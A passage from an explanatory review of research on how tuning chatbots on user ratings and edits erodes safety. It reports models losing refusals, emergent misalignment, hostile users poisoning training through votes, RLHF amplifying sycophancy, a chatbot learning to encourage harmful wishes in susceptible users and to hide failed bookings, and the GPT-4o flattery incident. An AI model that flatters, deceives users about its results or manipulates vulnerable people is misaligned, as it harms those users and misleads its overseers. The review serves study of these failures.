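Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred reply and the other reply. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the higher the score, the more probability the preferred replies lost. Edit distance did not predict the loss, so a company can't rely on small edit distances to find the risky records in an edit log. But the test used pairs of separately written replies, and the result may not apply to edits that change only three words. The rejected reply in high-scoring pairs was often the longer one. If the same holds for edits, users who mostly shorten replies would supply some of the riskiest pairs.

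In ordinary chat, displacement often does little harm because many replies are about equally good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few replies are correct. Safety is another exception. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as refusing or complying. Refusals were always preferred to replies that complied, and a reward model ranked pairs with the same label. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals.

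After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training. None of the training pairs ranked compliance above refusal. The replies in the pairs were newly generated by the model being trained, so using such replies does not prevent this problem.

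Adding an SFT term to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 3, prevented the drop. Filtering the data worked better. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose further than with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data would leave a company that has few edits with very little to train on.

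*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with an SFT term and tracked the reward implied by the policy, which rises when a reply becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. This reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 for preferred replies but fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. The model had learned almost entirely by making rejected replies less likely. The experiment had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show how far the reward for preferred replies would otherwise have fallen. Other researchers are trying to change the loss itself, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) works out what a loss needs to keep preferred replies from becoming less likely.

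The nearest direct evidence on edits comes from Yao and colleagues and CH-Wang and colleagues, who both had trouble using DPO on revised replies that shared much of their text with the originals. We do not know whether harmful replies became more probable in either case.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Tuning can also make a model less safe when the data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, using one pass through each collection. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the most harmful rating.

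| Model | Tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost part of what they learned in safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful weakens its tendency to refuse.

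They also tried mixing safety examples, in which the reply refuses a harmful request, into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmful share fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and to 19.7% with 500, but rose to 22.1% with 1,000. Even the lowest share was more than three times the original 5.5%.

SFT on user edits is the same kind of training, so it could plausibly have the same effect. Yao and colleagues found that training on edits made their model worse at its original task, which is direct evidence of forgetting, but not of lost refusals.

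### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals may be fragile because they depend heavily on how a reply opens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful replies, it differed from its base model far more in the first few tokens than later on. The base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

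The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the second factor is 0.9. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001, the harmful reply has a probability of 0.0009, and lowering the second factor would reduce it little further. If later tuning raises the first factor to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.45. Tuning on helpful answers could do this by accident, because such answers seldom open with an apology. User edits could do it more directly, since a user who deletes "I'm sorry, but" from a reply changes exactly these tokens. The experiments did not test this.

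One remedy is to extend safety training deeper into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 safety examples. About half the time, the example began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful reply and then switched to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with answers it had given before this training. When tests began the reply with harmful text, the original model continued it in 42 to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3 to 5%. The model's win rate on a helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5% after retraining. Later tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained model's safety less than the original's, but tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

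The other remedy restricts how much later tuning can change the opening. It multiplies the usual SFT update for each token by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\Big(\beta_t \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After a rise of 1 nat in log-probability, the third token has a weight of 0.24 and the thirtieth has a weight of 0.95. Training therefore soon stops changing the opening of the reply but continues to change the rest. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose share of harmful replies was 1.5% before tuning. The scores for summaries and database queries measure word overlap with reference answers, and the mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers.

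| Tuning data | Harmful replies, plain SFT | Harmful replies, restricted | Task score, plain SFT | Task score, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The restriction kept most of the original safety with little loss of task performance, except in mathematics, where the loss was larger. A Gemma model hardly needed it, because plain SFT on the same data raised its share of harmful replies only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. A model's vulnerability evidently depends on its earlier training. In a companion bot, the restriction would also slow learning from harmless edits to the openings of replies.

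Later researchers have looked for other ways to keep models safe beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a version of DPO with staged training lowered the log-probability of unsafe replies about three times as much as ordinary DPO, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models hold more information about harm than their replies show. When researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a partly written reply, the network's activity at that marker clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so better the longer the reply was.

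### A narrow fault that spreads

A model that loses its refusals complies with harmful requests. Some tuning also makes a model volunteer harmful ideas on subjects that the data never covered. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. After they tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with hidden security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

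Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Tuning on the incorrect answers from any field made the model broadly misaligned, but tuning on the correct ones did not. A model tuned on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which reviewers would catch more easily.

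Wang and colleagues also got the effect without giving the model bad text to copy. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. Ratings that favour bad replies might therefore do similar harm, though an automatic grader scored the answers in this study, not real users. In mixed datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure.

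The leading explanation is based on the idea that a model can play many characters. Suppose that, of the speakers who would fit a conversation, one in 1,000 is malicious and gives bad advice half the time, while the rest are helpful and give bad advice 1% of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the chance that the speaker is malicious is 5%, and after two it is 71%. If tuning works in roughly this way, a model that learns to give bad advice also becomes more likely to do whatever else a malicious character would do. This would explain why the security course made a difference, since a teacher has a good reason to write flawed code. The rival explanation is that some of the changes optimisation makes to improve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

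Experiments on the networks' internal activity give the first explanation some support. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was typical of speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it improved the badly tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that triggered similar patterns in four open models, and found stories about villains and domination.

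But the effect is less dependable than the first results suggested. When Nadaf tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the security-course version. The character explanation predicts the opposite, although measurements of the first training step were in the expected direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data could change the outcome. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

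Researchers have tested ways to reverse and prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had tuned on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason to be wary of such quick recoveries, because its models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

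Nadaf cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% by blocking the relevant activity inside the network throughout tuning, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being tuned for. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five preventive measures. A KL penalty worked well against misalignment but hindered learning when a harmless task required behaviour unlike the original model's. Mixing in random good examples interfered less with learning, but it gave weaker protection and made replies less coherent.

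The best results came from choosing the good examples by a score:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}}$$

The two losses measure how improbable an example's answer is, per token, under deliberately misaligned models and under the original model. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, and an answer equally probable under both scores 0. A misaligned model would fit high-scoring examples badly, so training on them works against misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues left out refusals because including them had led to incoherent answers.

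Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, which may help developers know where to look for problems.

It is unclear whether the effects of many edits like "You don't need her" would spread in this way. Such edits are manipulative, and Vetter and colleagues found that manipulation was among the traits strengthened in misaligned models. However, most of the bad data in these experiments came from language models, not people. When Wang and colleagues tuned on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

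### Feedback from a few hostile users

The trolls who talked to BlenderBot showed that some users will give false feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage one such user could do to a shared model using only ordinary messages and votes. They simulated the feedback log and used KTO to tune Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. In one test, 200 of the 2,000 records were hostile and promoted a false claim about an invented animal. When the tuned model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem.

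A few hostile users can influence a model even when honest users far outnumber them, contrary to what companies often assume. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 73% of the time with 100 hostile records among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without them. The number of hostile records mattered more than their share of the log. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because hostile votes all push the model in the same direction, and ordinary votes don't counteract them because they concern other matters.

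The danger is smaller in normal conversation, where people rarely ask a model to pick between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the false claims, the model generally answered from what it had learned earlier. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 records were hostile, the false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure coding habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open answers after just 200 hostile records. With DPO instead of KTO, the false claim about the invented animal appeared in 11% of forced choices and 5% of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

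Hillel and colleagues leave defences to future work. An obvious one is to cap the number of records from any one user, but their results suggest that the cap would have to be low. OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts for InstructGPT, and the same limit on votes would have let through every hostile record in the test with the invented animal. The cap also couldn't safely be raised as the log grew, and one person with several accounts could get round it. Ju and colleagues' filter, which checks each user's whole record, has at least worked in tests, though not against every kind of troll.

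Edits may be riskier than votes, because a voter can only promote text that the model has written, while an editor can write new text. In one version of their experiment, Hillel and colleagues also put the false replies straight into the training data, and the model then repeated the falsehoods in 93% of its open answers. A company that trains on unchecked edits gives its users nearly the same access to its training data. But the hostile records had to make up a tenth of the training data to reach that rate, and the researchers did not test how well fewer edits would work.

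## 2023 to 2025: models learn to please the people who rate them

Even users who rate honestly tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model tuned on their judgements may learn to agree with users who are wrong. A small bias in the judgements can be enough to cause this, because tuning can enlarge it.

### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which RLHF makes models more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method that uses a reward model and a KL penalty.

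Suppose a user states a false belief. The reference model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. Raters who compare the two kinds of reply choose the agreeing one with probability $q$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then earns an extra reward of $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.2 when $q$ is 55%. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of agreement become

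$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. The table shows how often the tuned model agrees with the false belief.

| Raters choose agreement | Model agrees, $\beta = 1$ | Model agrees, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
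| 60% | 39% | 96% |

Raters who favour agreement only slightly can thus produce a model that agrees far more often than they prefer it to. If they lean slightly towards correction, the same arithmetic makes agreement rare. The result also depends on how often the reference model agreed. If it did so in only 0.1% of its replies, raters who preferred agreement 55% of the time would raise that to just 0.7%.

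Best-of-N selection, the method Chai used, can amplify a bias of any size because it picks the highest-scoring reply, however small its lead. If candidates are equally good and the reward model adds a tiny bonus for agreement, an agreeing reply wins whenever the candidates include one. If each candidate has a 30% chance of agreeing with the user, that happens 76% of the time with four candidates and 99.7% of the time with 16. In practice, other differences in quality would often outweigh a tiny bonus.

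Such differences also complicate the first example. Shapira and colleagues prove that tuning increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. A few high-scoring replies can dominate that average. Suppose every correction scores 0.3, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Corrections score higher on average, and light tuning ($\beta = 1$) lowers the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 27%. Strong tuning ($\beta = 0.1$) raises it to 98%. A developer who tested only light tuning would wrongly expect strong tuning to reduce agreement too.

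The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a chatbot agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

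Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop tuning from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from every reply that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

Each $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies of that kind. In the example with raters at 55%, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels their bias and keeps agreement at 30%. Such replies are hard to detect during training, because users often only imply their beliefs and a model might learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not train a model with this penalty.

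### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that raters favour agreement. It first examines five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which gave more favourable feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

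The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

For each feature, $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's estimated effect. An effect of 0.24 would raise the chance that a rater prefers the reply with more of the feature from 50% to 56%. That is about the largest estimated effect of any feature, and agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which worked against agreeing with users who were wrong. In the example above, a bias of this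 size was enough to make agreement the usual reply.

Anthropic had used some of this data to train the reward model for Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues tested that reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less often as the misconceptions got harder.

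Tuning against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chatbot gave in less to wrong answers users suggested and repeated fewer of their mistakes. However, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as its reinforcement learning went on. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

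The judges in that study did not hold the beliefs in question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. In a live product, the users who vote on or edit replies are usually the ones who wrote the prompts.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot advice on personal conflicts, where there is often no fact to check. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

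They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a conflict and a single AI reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers assigned some participants to a sycophantic AI and the rest to a non-sycophantic one. The table shows how much sycophancy changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Read about a conflict | Discussed their own conflict |
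|---|---|---|
| How right the person was | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Participants gave their ratings right after reading or chatting, so the ratings don't show whether anyone later failed to apologise. But a company that trained on the quality ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to make up with the other person.

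The results don't clearly support the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts. Participants who only read about someone else's conflict liked the sycophantic reply just as much, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Learning which users to please

A chatbot can also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A chatbot based on Llama 3 8B talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated each conversation. They used KTO to train the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases.

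| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that more users took them |
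| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

In these tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix in which most users rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave those users harmful encouragement and continued to give the others sensible advice.

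Among 100 users, 98 may prefer sound advice while 2 susceptible users prefer encouragement of a harmful wish. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98 users, and one that always encourages the wish pleases 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training for the highest rating favours telling them apart, provided that something in the conversation reveals which group a user is in. In one version of the experiment, the user descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible, and the chatbot still learned to single them out.

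Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in publicly available safety data, made little difference to the model's behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data trained the model to behave well in general, but the ratings still rewarded bad behaviour towards a recognisable group of users.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The ratings still rewarded it for not admitting the failures, so it learned to discourage users from travelling,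 for example by bringing up the weather.

Standard tests often missed the change. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed in many cases, and in the therapy setting with 2% susceptible users they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some models' scores but not their behavior. A test without susceptible users can't show how the chatbot treats them, so a developer would have to examine conversations like those in the training data to find the problem.

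The experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and they concede that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. The result about targeting assumes only that a small share of real users reward replies that harm them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered the chatbot. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

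OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, said that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings.

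The second account describes the ratings as one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

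Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so, like the new reward signal, they would favor a flattering model if users liked flattery.

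Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded favourably, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to block releases over concerns about personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

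OpenAI still regarded the ratings as useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could fail. The amplification argument suggests a middle position, that a small bias in the ratings does little harm when another reward outweighs it. OpenAI believed it had weakened such a reward.

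### What measurements from 2026 add

Counting how often a model changes its answer can give a misleading picture of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as the gap between two log-probabilities:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

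The "push" of a claim is how much it reduces this gap. If a model assigns its own answer three times the probability of the suggested one, the gap is 1.1, and a push of 2 changes its answer. If it assigns its own answer 100 times the probability, the gap is 4.6, and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. The second model would look less sycophantic even though the claim pushed both equally.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test 13 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five open families, including base models and versions tuned from them. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more for a professor's claim than for an unreliable stranger's. Tuning often made these shifts larger but largely preserved which sources had more influence.

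Models mostly began giving in to user objections after tuning. When a user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept it. The released chat models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and 6 to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user objected and named a wrong alternative, the chat models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 52% when the user made the same suggestion before they answered.

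Preference tuning did not always make models more likely to give in to suggestions. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. Qwen2.5's chat model resisted suggestions well when its confidence in its answer was high, so a tuned model does not necessarily give in.

These models date from around 2024 and are far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026. The study also leaves out models that reason before answering, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that researchers were not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

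### The case for learning from users

Besides approving or disapproving of answers, users point out mistakes and explain what they wanted. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that models should learn from this. They studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 27% of user messages repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as a missing requirement, while only 1% were praise.

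Jin and colleagues turned the feedback into training data resembling user edits, except that the model did the rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B revised its earlier reply using the user's next message, and each preference pair ranked the revision above the original. The model then trained on these pairs using DPO, with a short profile of the user's tastes in the prompt. For requests without feedback, a second method generated 64 replies, and a reward model that also saw the profile chose the best and the worst.

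OpenAI's o3 compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won when the test prompts included no profile.

| Training | Fits the user's tastes | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| New replies written without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Choices by a reward model without the profile | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
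| Revisions using the feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Choices by a reward model with the profile | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Ten human participants also preferred both new methods to the original Llama model, in 73% and 74% of comparisons. Users' feedback accounts for only part of the gains. New replies written without the feedback raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and using it added another 5.7.

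A separate experiment on mathematics is stronger evidence that feedback can improve more than style. Simulated users told the model which step of a solution seemed wrong but did not give the right answer. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also used WildChat, along with a second collection of chats, LMSYS, and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write better replies where users had been dissatisfied, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to copy them. The table shows the WildChat results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests. Higher scores are better.

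| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on positive and negative feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users were dissatisfied | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, using what the user said | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

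Using the content of the feedback gave the best results on short questions but much worse results on WildBench than ignoring it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely. Praise was also an unreliable signal, since messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some LMSYS users praised the model for helping with requests it should have refused.

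The two groups started from some of the same conversations. Liu and colleagues used SFT on replies from a stronger model, while Jin and colleagues trained the model on its own revisions with DPO and found that SFT on their data worked less well. Jin's group also left out users with very few or very many conversations, and kept only revisions that a reward model scored at least as high as the original, among other quality checks. With the checks on the revisions, the score on the user-based test rose by 23.4 points. Without them it rose by only 2.5, much closer to the mixed results of Liu and colleagues.

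Good filtering therefore seems to matter more than the amount of feedback, but this filter relies on a reward model, and reward models can give agreeable replies higher scores, as people do. If this one does so as often as those that Shapira and colleagues tested, the filter would sometimes discard a revision that corrects the user and keep one that flatters them. Jin and colleagues did not test their models for sycophancy. Their users also differed from those of companion bots, since 85% of a sample preferred a serious, formal tone and only 5% a casual, friendly one.

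## 2025 and 2026: what can be proved about tuning on edits

Unlike an experiment on one model and one log, a proof applies to every model and log that meet its conditions. Misra and colleagues published several proofs about user edits in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They put an upper limit on how much more editing a tuned chatbot's replies will need than those of the best possible policy. How useful the proofs are depends on how they define "best" and on whether people edit in the way the proofs assume.

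### The best policy is the least edited one

Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who gets reply $y$ in context $x$ turns it into $y'$, where $y'$ may be $y$ itself. This function describes the editing habits of everyone in the log. The expected cost $c(x,y)$ of a reply is its average edit cost over everything users might do to it. If one user in five rewrites a reply at an edit cost of 8 and the rest leave it unchanged, its expected cost is 1.6.

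Misra and colleagues look for the policy that minimises this cost plus a KL penalty:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c(x,y) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of contexts. This is the standard tuning objective with the negative of the edit cost as the reward, so its solution has the form already derived for DPO:

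$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

In all the theorems, "optimal" means this policy. Truth, safety and the user's welfare matter only if they change how much people edit.

In the example of the quarrel with the sister, suppose the bot has only two possible replies, the suggestion to call her and the possessive "Stay with me tonight. You don't need her." The reference model is 1,000 times as likely to suggest the call as to give the possessive reply. Users rewrite the suggestion to call as the possessive reply 20% of the time, and they make the opposite change 2% of the time. Either rewrite has a cost of 8, so the expected cost is 1.6 for the suggestion to call and 0.16 for the possessive reply. The optimal policy gives the possessive reply 0.4% of the time if $\beta = 1$, 91% if $\beta = 0.156$, and 99.9% if $\beta = 0.1$.

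### Where repeated editing would settle

To connect users' edits with the optimal policy, Misra and colleagues assume what they call the balance equation. For any two replies $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

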